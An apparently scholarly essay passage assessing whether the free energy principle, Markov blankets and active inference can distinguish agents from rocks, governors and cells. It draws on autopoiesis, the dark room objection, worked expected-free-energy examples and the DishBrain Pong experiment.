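The last reply is to accept the argument about the rock but deny that it is an objection. If the free energy principle only describes things that last, it should apply to rocks, and nobody should expect it to identify agents.

Its proponents have not always presented it so modestly. In 2007, Friston and Stephan contrasted the plant with the stone to explain what is special about living things. Friston's 2013 paper on systems that appear to preserve their own integrity is titled "Life as we know it". By 2019 he was starting from what it takes for something to exist, alive or not.

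In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues compare a broad class of systems to thermostats and say that such systems look as if they behave purposefully. They reserve apparent agency for a narrower class that they call strange particles. A strange particle's actions affect its interior only indirectly, so it can look as if it is inferring what it has done. Even then, they say only that this description "may be apt" for agents. But they begin one section with Haldane's 1932 remark that we may ultimately find life and mind, at least in rudimentary form, throughout the universe, and Parr and colleagues still left out the "as if" in 2025.

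So the principle was at times meant to explain agency, although several recent statements are more careful than the earlier ones. The modest reading is still the one the mathematics supports. It also fits the range of interpretations that Bruineberg describes in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*. Some philosophers see the principle as a theory of a brain that infers the causes of its sensations, some as a theory of control, and others as a theory of how an animal responds to the possibilities for action around it. Each interpretation treats agency differently, which would be odd if the principle itself defined agency.

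*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* states the modest view most directly, even though it defends the principle against nearly all of Byrnes's other criticisms. It holds that active inference is a theory of agency but the principle itself is not. In the version based on trajectories, the inside of a system encodes beliefs about events outside it over the same period. An agent also needs beliefs about the future, including the future it is trying to bring about, and the post says that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the first kind of belief to the second. It suggests treating active inference as a theory that the principle inspired rather than one that follows from it, which would make preferences an assumption of active inference.

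One experiment may support the connection between Markov blankets and agency. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong, with feedback based on ideas from active inference. They reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, which they did not see in control conditions. The result is evidence about neurons, but it can't show that a boundary gives a system goals, because the control cultures had boundaries too.

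Moving from the free energy principle to active inference answers the objection about the rock, since nobody has to model a rock as having preferences. The objection about the governor remains, because Baltieri and colleagues described a governor using active inference. Their governor had a preferred angle, a prediction error and a rule for action, but it never compared possible actions.

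## Self-producing organisms and goals that do not serve survival

The rock and the governor show that having a boundary and tending to persist are not enough for agency. Both could still be necessary, but two kinds of case cast doubt on this. Living cells constantly take their boundaries apart and rebuild them, so it isn't obvious that they have the stable blanket the theory requires. And some animals, including people, pursue goals that kill them.

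### How a cell keeps itself going

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are "autopoietic", or self-producing. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) explain in *Laying down a forking path* that, by this definition, a living system is a network of chemical processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. For example, a cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane stops the metabolism from dispersing.

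This circular arrangement is called operational closure. To look for it, van Es and Kirchhoff list the processes in and around a system and draw an arrow from each process to any other that it helps to keep going. A group of processes is closed if each one both supports and depends on another in the group. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane allows controlled exchange with the surroundings, and the exchange brings in nutrients for metabolism. Sunlight may support the loop from outside, but the cell does nothing to keep the sun shining, so the sun isn't part of the loop. On a beach, moving water carries a pebble and grinds it against other stones, but the grinding does nothing to keep the water moving, so the arrows don't form a loop and the pebble isn't operationally closed.

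The second requirement is precariousness. Van Es and Kirchhoff call a process precarious if it would stop without the processes that support it. Under the enactive approach, a school of thought about mind and life that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work, a system is autonomous if it is both closed and precarious.

The water cycle seems to pass this test too. Evaporation feeds the clouds, rain refills the sea, and each would eventually stop without the other. Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares the water cycle with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022). The centre monitors millions of sensors and adjusts prices and reserves to keep the grid at 400 kilovolts. It runs on electricity itself, so if it failed to do this, it would shut down once its backup generators ran out. But its wires and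 transistors would remain intact, and it could resume work once someone restored the power. A cell without energy, however, loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again.

Nave therefore looks for precariousness in a system's parts, which must decay unless the system's own activity keeps renewing them. She draws on work by the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who describe organisms in terms of constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, that channel flows of matter and energy. In an organism, these flows also rebuild the constraints, a condition that the control centre and the weather do not meet.

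The contrast is a little less sharp than Nave suggests. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years with their metabolism halted, and many resume development after thawing, much as a laptop restarts after being switched off. Nave could answer that an embryo soon falls apart at room temperature, and that the clinic prevents this by keeping it cold. That seems right, but it means an organism's precariousness depends partly on where it is.

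### A boundary that keeps being replaced

Nave finds it odd that Friston denied a blanket to the candle flame but not to the cell, whose molecules are also constantly replaced. By one estimate she cites, a slime mould replaces its whole membrane every four to ten minutes. The proteins in a non-dividing mammalian cell turn over in about two days, and a person replaces roughly 0.2 per cent of their cell mass each day. A molecule outside a cell can also pass through the membrane and act on the molecules inside. If the internal, external and blanket states belong to particular molecules, the partition breaks down long before the cell dies. In her commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), Nave concludes that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms, or of any model that captures the conditions organisms need to exist.

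Molecular turnover is a serious problem for a blanket made of particular molecules, but a modeller can choose other variables. The concentration of glucose in a cell is still the same variable after all the glucose molecules have been replaced. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm lets a component start as part of the environment and later become part of the boundary. Nave accepts that we could describe an organism this way, just as we count a car with new wheels as the same car.

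She objects that the description then leaves out the most important difference between a car and a cell, which is that a cell must renew its membrane, while replacing a car's wheels is optional. A Markov blanket can show how a structure limits what happens around it, but not whether those events maintain the structure. For example, when two pendulums hang from the same beam, the beam is their blanket whether they are swinging or still.

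Nave also objects that the free energy account needs the variables and equations to stay fixed, whereas organisms change these too. The bacterium *E. coli* normally lives on glucose, but it switches on genes for digesting lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is available. Some quiet grasshoppers turn into swarming locusts with different bodies. Nave argues, following the theorists Giuseppe Longo, Montévil and Stuart Kauffman, that nobody can specify in advance a larger space of possible states in which each change is a move from one region to another. On one hypothesis, *E. coli* got one of its genes for digesting lactose from another organism. Before that, nobody modelling the bacterium would have had reason to include lactose digestion among its possible states.

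In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the book that developed from this work, Nave applies the argument to recent defences of the free energy principle. Some advocates respond to the worry that the principle fits any stable object by denying that organisms have a special kind of purpose. Nave thinks this is the wrong conclusion, and that the principle fits everything because it can't describe the instability that sets organisms apart. A reviewer for *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences* called the book "an important reference for understanding the limits of physical reductionism".

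Nave's argument about unpredictable change is the part of her case that is easier to dispute. Nobody could have written down the equations beforehand, but that may be only because biologists knew too little. The trajectory-based version of the principle also needs the equations to hold only over the interval being studied, which might be an hour. Her objection is therefore strong against the claim that one fixed model defines an organism throughout its life, but much weaker against a model of what a bacterium does over a few hours.

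It is also unclear how much self-production reveals about goals. A cell could keep rebuilding its membrane and still be unable to change course when its food moves. Its precariousness gives it something to lose, which may be why we naturally say that things go well or badly for a cell but not for a pebble. But we can't infer from this what the cell is pursuing at a given moment, or whether it is pursuing anything.

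### Structure and organisation

Friston described maintaining a steady state as a kind of structural integrity, and claimed that autopoiesis followed from his analysis. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that he relies on a loose analogy and never works from the definition of autopoiesis. They say that he and other writers on the free energy principle overlook Maturana and Varela's distinction between a system's organisation and its structure. A system's organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of system it is, and its structure is the particular set of parts and relations that realises that organisation at a given time.

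An organism's structure can change while its organisation persists, and the reverse is also possible. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, its structure changes almost completely, but its organisation survives because it goes on producing itself. A beetle trapped in amber may keep its shape for millions of years, but it lost its organisation when it died. A theory that measures how well something stays within its usual states will rank the beetle above the caterpillar, which is the wrong order if we want to know which is alive.

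Di Paolo and colleagues also object to equating a Markov blanket with the process by which a cell marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell makes its membrane, whereas screening is a fact about probabilities that nothing in the system has to bring about. They note a resemblance to a procedure that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described in 1962, in which one takes a large system with fixed laws, lets it settle, then splits it in two and calls one part "organism" and the other "environment". The "organism" will be remarkably good at surviving the disturbances that the "environment" produces, but only because anything that could not survive them has already gone.

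Their deeper disagreement with the principle concerns history. In the enactive view, an agent can change how it is able to interact with the world. Someone who learns to swim, for example, can then cross a river that would once have drowned her. Such changes can add new variables and even change the laws that describe the system, which Di Paolo and colleagues consider incompatible with a steady state. They limit this claim to the principle as it stood in 2022 and say they have no proof that a later version must fail. The trajectory version no longer needs a steady state, so it answers part of the objection. But a trajectory can be highly probable even if the system does not produce itself along it, as with the beetle in the amber.

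### Building closure out of blankets

Van Es and Kirchhoff think that the principle can accommodate some of this. In 2021, before Nave's commentary, they tried to express closure and precariousness in terms of blankets. They give each process in a cell its own blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole network. If metabolism supports membrane production, the active states of metabolism largely determine the sensory states of membrane production, so those inputs are unsurprising once we know what the metabolism is doing. A network would be closed if its processes were tightly linked in this way and the links formed a loop.

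They acknowledge several limits. A shingle beach, like a cell, consists of things with Markov blankets inside a larger blanket, so nesting doesn't distinguish the two. In the free energy literature, coupling means mutual influence, but one process can support another without being supported in return. Tightly coupled processes can also disrupt each other. Two plants that poison each other's roots might have closely correlated growth rates, but we couldn't tell from the correlation that each was killing the other.

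Precariousness causes a different problem. To explain why the network as a whole is precarious, van Es and Kirchhoff can point out that a system far from equilibrium needs continual exchange with its environment. Within the network, however, the description makes cells too fragile. When one process stops, it sends improbable inputs to the processes that depend on it. If improbable inputs mean likely breakdown, those processes also stop, and the failure spreads until every process has stopped. But many real networks have backups that take over when a process fails.

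Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the principle can emulate a limited version of autonomy, and they call their attempt a proof of concept. Their attempt shows that someone who already knows which processes support which can describe the resulting system using Markov blankets. But the distinction between supporting a process and merely influencing it comes from the biology, where researchers usually find it by removing one process and seeing what happens to the others.

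### Two accounts that begin with the organism

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency in 2009 that does not rely on Markov blankets. Under their definition, an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. A swimming bacterium meets the first condition by producing itself. It meets the second because it uses its own energy to turn its flagella, unlike one drifting in a current. It meets the third if it adjusts its swimming so that it tends to reach food, since it can then do better or worse by a standard that follows from its own need to eat.

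The thermostat fails the first condition because an engineer decided what counts as part of it and what temperature it should maintain. On this account, a bacterium that settles in a place with no food has failed by its own standard, however probable that outcome was. This is a clear advantage over the free energy account, where the norm was just the state the system usually ended up in.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw finer distinctions. They start from a diagram of a cell that makes and assembles its own components, then delete relations from the diagram one at a time and ask what the weaker systems can still do. This gives them four conditions:

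| Condition | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | rebuild the constraints that make it up while exchanging matter with its surroundings |
| Goal-directedness | tend to maintain or reach conditions in which it stays viable |
| Agency | adjust its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | change the variables, abilities and norms that determine what will count as viable for it |

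"Goal-directedness" here is close to what "regulation" has meant so far, and agency requires more. The conditions are only partially ordered, so a system needn't acquire them one after another, and López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against reading them as an evolutionary ladder. Time matters because a cell's constraints wear out at different rates. The cell has to replace an enzyme before its loss stops the reactions that produce it, which López-Díaz and Gershenson see as a primitive form of anticipation.

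In this theory, Markov blankets and active inference are derived tools. A biologist first finds out whether a system rebuilds its own constraints and anticipates, and can then draw a blanket around it to model what it does. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that free-energy formalisms alone aren't enough to identify which systems produce the boundaries that make the description biologically meaningful. Checking for these conditions first is sensible, though their list of measurable signs for each one is still provisional.

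López-Díaz and Gershenson are less fair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whom they group with Ashby as defining agency by robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation. They object that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all be stable. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require a system to define its own individuality, which was meant to deal with such cases and clearly excludes the thermostat. A more serious difficulty is that both accounts tie goals to staying alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent helps sustain itself by regulating its interactions with the environment, and López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness in terms of viability.

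### Goals that end a life

Pacific salmon stop eating when they leave the sea, swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. A salmon that meets a fallen tree looks for a way round it, so its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense used so far, even though spawning does nothing to keep the salmon alive.

People can give up their lives more deliberately. A father runs into a burning house because he thinks his daughter is inside, and he would turn back if he saw her on the lawn. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food until the government releases her friends, and she would eat again if it did. We can identify each person's goal by asking what would make them stop, and neither person's goal is their own safety.

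These people still have to stay alive while they act. The prisoner's heart has to keep beating while she refuses food, and her body goes on regulating its temperature. But anything that does something must exist while doing it, so this gives us no reason to think that goals are about persisting.

A better enactivist reply is that self-production explains how norms arose in the first place, and that an organism can later acquire others. Di Paolo and colleagues say that agents can take in different sources of norms as they develop, and a political cause could be one such source. I find this plausible in the prisoner's case.

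But self-production then explains only how she came to have norms at all, and we need something else to identify her norm as freedom for her friends.

Natural selection explains the salmon differently. Suppose a cautious fish lives for ten years and leaves two surviving offspring, while a reckless one lives for three years and leaves four. If recklessness is inherited, it will spread, even though reckless fish die sooner. In *Life, Mind, Agency* (2022), Walter Veit and Heather Browning argue that the free energy principle lacks a convincing account of how minimising free energy would help an organism to survive and reproduce. They see no reason to believe a claim once made by Friston and others, that fitness and negative free energy are "the same thing", since an expectation and a number of offspring don't look like the same kind of quantity. They also doubt the weaker claim that minimising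 free energy usually increases fitness, and cite the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that there will always be a gap between what is typical and what is good.

### The dark room

Veit and Browning's example is the best-known objection to the free energy principle. If organisms act to avoid surprising inputs, they should find a dark room, where nothing surprising happens, and stay there, but animals don't do this.

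The standard answer, which Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark gave in 2012, is that surprisal depends on the kind of creature in the room. Suppose an animal spends two thirds of its time in a dark den and the rest outside looking for food. If we consider only its location, being in the den has a surprisal of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and being outside has a surprisal of ln 3, or 1.10, so the animal should never leave. But it will starve if it stays in for a week. If such animals are starving in their dens only one thousandth of the time, that state has a surprisal of 6.9, and going out is much less surprising than staying in.

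This answers the objection as stated, because the principle doesn't imply that animals should sit in the dark. However, the figures came from watching what the animals do. If they had spent their whole lives in caves without starving, the same calculation would have favoured staying in the cave. The calculation therefore leaves open why this animal has the expectations of a forager. The obvious explanation, and the evolutionary one that Veit and Browning want, is that its ancestors left more offspring if they went out to eat.

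Defenders also say that an organism minimises free energy over the long run, so it can accept some surprise now to explore. Nave replies that this explains temporary excursions but not permanent changes. She cites a study of mobile phone records in which people's locations over three months were 93 per cent predictable. One of those people might still emigrate afterwards and never return. If staying alive meant keeping to one pattern of probable states, emigrating would be a kind of death.

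### Lineages and typical lives

Nave reports a suggestion by Ramstead and others that the free energy principle applies to species as well as to individuals, so what persists may be the lineage. This fits the salmon and the father who dies saving his daughter fairly well, since their lineages continue. It doesn't fit a father who dies for an adopted child, or a prisoner with no children, unless we also count the survival of their community or cause, and by that standard almost any sacrifice preserves something.

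In a more careful version, what persists is a typical course of life. Dying after spawning is normal for a Pacific salmon, so a model based on whole trajectories can treat its death as expected. But suppose a female lays 3,000 eggs. In a stable population, only two of them, on average, will survive to breed. The typical salmon therefore dies young, often eaten by another animal, and if the most likely trajectory is the preferred one, the model implies that salmon prefer this early death.

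We could avoid this by counting only the salmon that reach the river as adults. That is reasonable for a biologist who studies spawning, but we need a reason to think those few lives show what salmon pursue. The natural reason is that they end in reproduction, which means we have chosen the trajectories by their fitness rather than their probability.

Nave objects to the move to the species because we can't choose a scale just because it makes the principle true. For humans, the species-level distribution would cover so many possible lives that we could learn very little from it about any one of them. The distribution also keeps changing. Nave's great-grandmother was born before anyone had flown over the Atlantic in an aeroplane, and lived to see such flights become ordinary.

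A supporter could answer the complaint by naming the population, the variables and the period before looking at the data. They might predict that nearly all the adult salmon entering a certain river this autumn will spawn and die by the end of winter. If half of them swam back to sea, the prediction would be wrong, but the supporter would revise the distribution for these salmon and keep the principle, which Friston and colleagues say can't be falsified. Since the supporter would keep the principle whether or not the salmon died, their deaths can't be evidence for it.

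The prisoner's refusal to eat is harder to describe as typical behaviour. Most people eat every day, and so did she until last week, so her refusal is improbable given either her species or her own history. If the government releases her friends tomorrow, she will probably eat. We can predict this from her demand for their release, but not from how often she has eaten. An active-inference model could include the demand as a preference, but only if the modeller already knew what she wanted.

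## What planning adds to a boundary

The Watt governor never compared one action with another, and the prisoner's hunger strike makes sense only to someone who knows what she is demanding. Proponents of the free energy principle have tried to account for both the comparison of actions and the goals behind them by adding conditions that only some systems with Markov blankets meet. These conditions support treating a blanket as a mark of agency only if they follow from having a blanket.

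### Pendulums that could change beams

Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam tend to fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century. Each swing moves the beam slightly, and the beam nudges the other pendulum. Clamping the beam stops the pendulums from synchronising. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, treat the beam as a Markov blanket, because someone who knows how it moves learns nothing more about one pendulum from the other. Since the pendulums swing together, we could work out the position of one from that of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore describe each pendulum as a model of its partner, and call what the pendulums do "mere active inference".

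In "The Markov blankets of life", Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that having a Markov blanket is not enough to make a system autonomous. They also require "adaptive active inference", in which a system predicts the results of several possible actions and selects one by its expected free energy, a score for future courses of action. They imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam, and suggest that such a pendulum would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum further along.

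The jumping pendulum needs a model of what would happen on other beams, a way to rank those possibilities and the ability to move between beams. An ordinary pendulum has the same blanket but lacks all three, so none of them follows from having a blanket. The blanket also doesn't explain why the pendulum is still the same one after a jump, because each jump replaces one beam with another.

This distinction gives proponents a good answer to the governor, which has only one response to a fast engine, but it is harder to apply to simple organisms. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a living thing must have a model that extends into the future to deal with disturbances that threaten its internal balance. But the governor deals with disturbances without one, and so does a person who sweats on a hot day. In their later paper on trajectories, Friston and colleagues describe chemotaxis, the movement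 of cells along a chemical gradient, as a largely reflexive response. Many bacteria therefore aren't autonomous in the 2018 sense unless reflexes count as choosing, in which case it is hard to see why the governor should be excluded.

Kirchhoff and colleagues also describe a creature that can't swim and comes to a river for the first time. It has no expectations about water, so the novelty of going in attracts it. Some of these creatures drown. A few generations later, their relatives keep away from the bank, because natural selection has given them the prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water. This is a sensible account of where a preference might come from, but the blanket plays no part in it, since the creatures that drowned also had one and may have been just as good at comparing actions.

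The paper then suggests, rather counterintuitively by its own account, that the ultimate aim of this planning is to become like one of Huygens' pendulums, in a world with no uncertainty about what to do. Its example is the sea squirt, which digests its own brain after settling in the right place. The paper supposes that people haven't reached this state because other people are so hard to predict. That may be true, but a chess player could come close to it by playing only opponents she always beats, and most players would find that dull.

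### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

Friston and colleagues add conditions differently, by sorting bounded things into kinds. The "particles" can be any size, but their internal trajectories must encode beliefs about external trajectories. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of particle | Defining condition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | no active states | a thermometer too small to affect the lake it is in |
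| Active | at least one active state | a pollen grain that pushes on the water around it |
| Conservative | active, with negligible noise in its boundary and interior | a boulder |
| Strange | conservative, with active states that do not directly influence internal states | a person, or a thermostat |

An outside observer could never find out whether an inert particle was inferring anything, because nothing inside it affects the world. Friston and colleagues therefore restrict claims about mind to active particles, which they say prevents the principle from implying that everything has a mind. But this restriction is weak, because even a pebble has active states under the division that van Es and Kirchhoff proposed, since heat from its interior passes through them into the air.

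In a conservative particle, random fluctuations average away, so its sensory states fully determine what it does. Friston and colleagues say that all large objects arguably meet this condition. They prove that the surprisal of such a particle's behaviour equals its expected free energy, and conclude that the particle looks as if it has a purpose. Its surroundings don't look this way because they are still subject to noise. This difference partly answers the earlier difficulty that the garden encodes a belief about the room just as the room does about the garden. But it comes from a lack of noise, which large objects have just by being large. A boulder rolling through gusty air is less noisy than the air, but that doesn't give the boulder a purpose.

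A strange particle has to infer its own actions, along with everything else that might have caused its sensations. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that seems, to an observer, to search for food. On their account, the fish believes that it is being carried through the water and that, by good luck, this brings food to its mouth. They add that the fish could still learn to associate certain internal signals with what it senses next, and so discover that it has some control.

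This condition excludes the boulder, whose outer layers directly warm or cool the layers beneath them. The thermostat probably meets it, because the heater affects the controller only by warming the room, which the thermometer then measures. If the controller also keeps a record of the readings, so that different temperature histories leave it in different states, it can meet the rest of the definition. Friston and colleagues don't discuss thermostats in connection with strange particles, but elsewhere they say that a thermostat shows a weak and perhaps trivial kind of "sentient" behaviour, meaning behaviour that rests on inference.

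Suppose an engineer runs a wire from the heater to the controller to report whether the heater is on. The thermostat is no longer strange, because the heater now influences the controller directly, even though the controller has better information about what the thermostat is doing. We could make it strange again by counting the wire as a second sensor. Neither version follows from the blanket, because the four prohibited influences leave active states free to affect internal ones. Ruling out that influence takes a fifth prohibition.

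Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that a strange particle can't know that it is the author of its actions. It has beliefs about its actions and the outside world but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent how those states affect its actions. They therefore add a second blanket inside the first. The states within this inner blanket encode beliefs about the other internal states and can act on them, somewhat as a person can shift her attention. The resulting "metacognitive" particle has beliefs about its beliefs.

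On this account, the particle's sense of agency is a belief about how its internal states and actions are related, and mutual information measures its strength. Suppose a person intends to move a cursor left or right equally often. If she believes the cursor follows her intention nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If she believes it follows her only half the time, as it would by chance, the mutual information is zero. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with how people behave in an experiment where they must work out which square on a screen they control.

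That prediction could turn out to be false, but it is about the sense of agency, which they distinguish from agency itself. Their only requirement for agency is that a particle's active states depend on its internal ones. A pebble meets this requirement because its surface temperature depends on its interior temperature, so the requirement is no stricter than the ones it was meant to build on.

### Scoring what has not happened yet

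All these proposals need some way to rank actions by their consequences. Variational free energy can't do this alone, because it scores a belief against observations that have already arrived. Expected free energy scores observations that an agent predicts. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives a compact version:

G(π) = Σ E[−ln g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a lower score is better. Both sums run over future time steps. At each step, x is the observation and z is the hidden state of the world. The preference distribution, g, gives a high probability to observations the agent is trying to bring about. E averages over the observations the agent's model predicts under π. The first term is the average surprisal of those observations under g. The second is the mutual information between the hidden state and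 the observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn.

Suppose a rat can enter one of two arms of a maze, and we score only what it finds there. In the familiar arm, it finds food 60 per cent of the time. In the rat's model, the new arm is equally likely to be good, with food 90 per cent of the time, or poor, with food 10 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of food there is 50 per cent. Visiting the familiar arm reveals nothing about the new one.

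We first give the rat a mild preference for food, with a probability of 0.8 for finding food and 0.2 for finding none. The surprisals are then 0.223 and 1.609. For the familiar arm, the preference term is 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609, or 0.778. For the new arm it is 0.916, which is worse. But visiting the new arm would also provide 0.368 nats of information about whether it is a good one. Subtracting this lowers the new arm's score to 0.548, below the familiar arm's 0.778, so the rat explores.

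We then make the preference much stronger, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

| | Chance of food | Information term | Score, mild preference | Score, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arm | 60% | 0 | 0.778 | 1.848 |
| New arm | 50% | 0.368 | 0.548 | 1.940 |

With the stronger preference, the rat goes to the familiar arm. Only g, which we wrote ourselves, differs between the two columns. The rat's boundary, its model of the maze and the number of steps it looks ahead are the same in both.

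Levine points out that writing preferences as probabilities loses nothing, because any bounded utility function over observations equals the logarithm of some preference distribution plus a constant. Without the information term, a rat that minimises the score is maximising expected utility. The information term makes the rat value learning directly, which Levine describes as a substitute that takes less computation than planning for every later use of the information.

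### Curiosity in the derivation and in the simulations

We can also divide the same score into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations a course of action is likely to produce and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. With the mild preference, the familiar arm has a risk of 0.105 and an ambiguity of 0.673, while the new arm has a risk of 0.223 and an ambiguity of 0.325. The new arm has the better score because it is less ambiguous. Once the rat knows whether the arm is good or poor, it can predict fairly well what it will find.

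However, when Friston and colleagues derive expected free energy for conservative particles, the ambiguity is the same for every course of action because such particles have no sensory noise, so it can't affect the ranking. If we make the ambiguity equal for the two arms, the familiar one scores better, 0.105 to 0.223. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant in the derivation, but they keep it in applications so that a simulated agent will seek out unambiguous situations.

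In one of their simulations, an agent sees a picture of a face through a small window. Its three hypotheses are that the face is upright, inverted or rotated. It has no preferences about what it sees, so it chooses each of eight eye movements only for the information it expects to gain. It becomes more confident about the picture with successive eye movements. It also avoids returning to the place it has just looked at, which people tend to avoid too.

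In another simulation, a jointed arm produces something like handwriting. Friston and colleagues gave the agent prior expectations about a sequence of locations that attract its finger, and the arm moved to produce the sensations it predicted. Both simulations are useful models of behaviour, but the researchers supplied the hypotheses for the first and the sequence of locations for the second, rather than getting them by finding a boundary.

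### A goal as an expectation to fulfil

Levine sums up the active-inference view of goals by saying that "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". A creature that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. On this view, perception and action both reduce a mismatch between expectation and observation, perception by changing the expectation and action by changing the world.

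The idea is attractive because it requires only one kind of quantity, but it leaves open whether a mismatch is resolved by revising the expectation or by acting. A cold person could reduce the mismatch by accepting that her temperature is 35 degrees. To make her put on a coat instead, the modeller has to keep the expectation fixed despite the evidence. Baltieri and colleagues did the same with the governor's balance angle.

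The person must also have an ordinary prediction, because she won't look for a coat unless she expects to get colder without one. She therefore needs two distributions, one for the temperature she forecasts if she does nothing and one for the temperature she prefers, 37 degrees. Levine's formula has to keep them separate. He explains that if the agent's forecast replaced the preference distribution, minimising expected surprisal would send the agent to the dark room.

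"Expectation" is a misleading name for the second distribution. A student may revise for an exam even though she is nearly certain she will fail it. When her tutor tells her that the exam will be harder than usual, her forecast gets worse, but she wants to pass just as much. We can still model her by making "pass" a highly probable observation in g, because that probability represents what she wants.

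### Looking further ahead

Some supporters of the free energy principle propose grading goal-directedness by temporal depth, meaning how far into the future a system's model reaches and whether it covers the results of actions the system might take. A cooling cup of tea and natural selection could both be described as minimising free energy, but neither has any temporal depth. The tea cools according to its present temperature and the room's, and natural selection favours organisms that do better now, without predicting what they will need later. A person who adds milk to her tea because she predicts that the tea would otherwise scald her has some temporal depth.

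Planning depth is a better scale than information length, which rises as a beach gets larger. It also correctly excludes the weather, which has no model of itself. But proponents haven't said how much depth an agent needs. Friston and colleagues write that they have been "deliberately vague" about how far ahead expected free energy extends. In their view, some conservative particles look only a short way ahead and respond by reflex, while others look much further ahead and show curiosity.

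Planning depth and flexibility can also vary independently. A squirrel in its first autumn buries nuts for a winter it has never experienced. Its behaviour serves an outcome months away, but it may be following an inherited routine without predicting anything beyond the next nut. The rat that finds another way round a blocked passage may be planning only a minute ahead, yet its behaviour shows its goal more clearly. To measure the squirrel's planning depth, a researcher would have to find out what it predicts, and couldn't infer this from how useful the nuts turn out to be.

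A more general obstacle to inferring depth from behaviour comes from the complete class theorem, which Friston and colleagues take to mean that for any behaviour and any preferences, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. A man who walks into a river might want to get wet, or he might want to stay dry and believe the river is a road. To choose between these explanations, we need to know something else about him, such as what he does when somebody shouts a warning.

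Temporal depth doesn't follow from the blanket either. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that the two are connected because a model that covers several timescales has layers, which they describe as nested blankets. This may describe a brain well, but nesting isn't enough for planning, since a shingle beach also has nested blankets and doesn't plan.

### Neurons playing Pong

In a 2022 experiment, Kagan and colleagues used the game Pong to test a prediction about living cells. They grew about 800,000 brain cells, taken from mouse embryos or derived from human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes and called the system DishBrain. Some electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation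 when it missed.

Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free energy principle that the cells would reorganise their activity to avoid unpredictable input. In 20-minute sessions, rallies grew longer only in the cultures that received this feedback. The cells had no conventional reward such as food or dopamine, so the result is some evidence that predictable input can serve as a reward.

The cells' improvement at Pong doesn't show that they had the goal of hitting the ball. The researchers gave them predictable input after hits, but could have given it after misses instead. If the theory is right, cultures under the reversed rule should learn to miss. That result would give us good reason to think that the cells' activity served predictability and that the game was incidental. The improvement doesn't show planning either, since cells could get better at Pong by gradually strengthening whatever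 responses tended to be followed by predictable input.

The wording caused most of the controversy. The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. This claim is much more modest than the title suggests, because many readers take sentience to mean a capacity to feel. In 2023, a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected that the claims of intelligence and sentience went beyond the evidence. "Sentient" in Friston's typology should not be assumed to mean able to feel either.

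### Working backwards from an intended state

Friston, Kagan and others returned to Pong in a 2023 paper, *Active inference and intentional behaviour*, which simulates the experiment and separates three grades of behaviour. A reactive system responds without modelling the consequences of its actions. A sentient system, in their sense, models those consequences and chooses between them. An intentional system also has an end state it is trying to reach, and plans backwards from it.

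The Tower of Hanoi, one of the paper's test problems, shows why the direction of planning matters. In a two-disc version, the smaller disc sits on the larger one on the left of three pegs. The player has to move both to the right-hand peg, one at a time, without putting the larger disc on the smaller. Someone who looks only one move ahead might put the smaller disc on the right-hand peg, since that gets one disc to its destination, but then the larger disc can't go there.

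The puzzle can be solved by working backwards from the goal. Before the last move, the large disc must be on the right and the small one in the middle. Before that, the large disc must be on the left, with the small one still in the middle. The first move is therefore to put the small disc in the middle. A planner that works backwards marks the states from which it can still reach the goal in the moves remaining, and rules out actions that lead to other states. According to the 2023 paper, this method produced adaptive behaviour quickly and efficiently, both in the Tower of Hanoi and in navigating a grid.

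This comes closer to intentional action than anything else in the free energy literature considered so far, because the simulated agent selects its behaviour using a representation of the outcome. If the intended peg changes from the right to the middle, the agent's first move changes too. But the modeller makes that change to the goal, and the agent's boundary stays where it was. We could not have learned which peg the agent was aiming for by studying the boundary beforehand.

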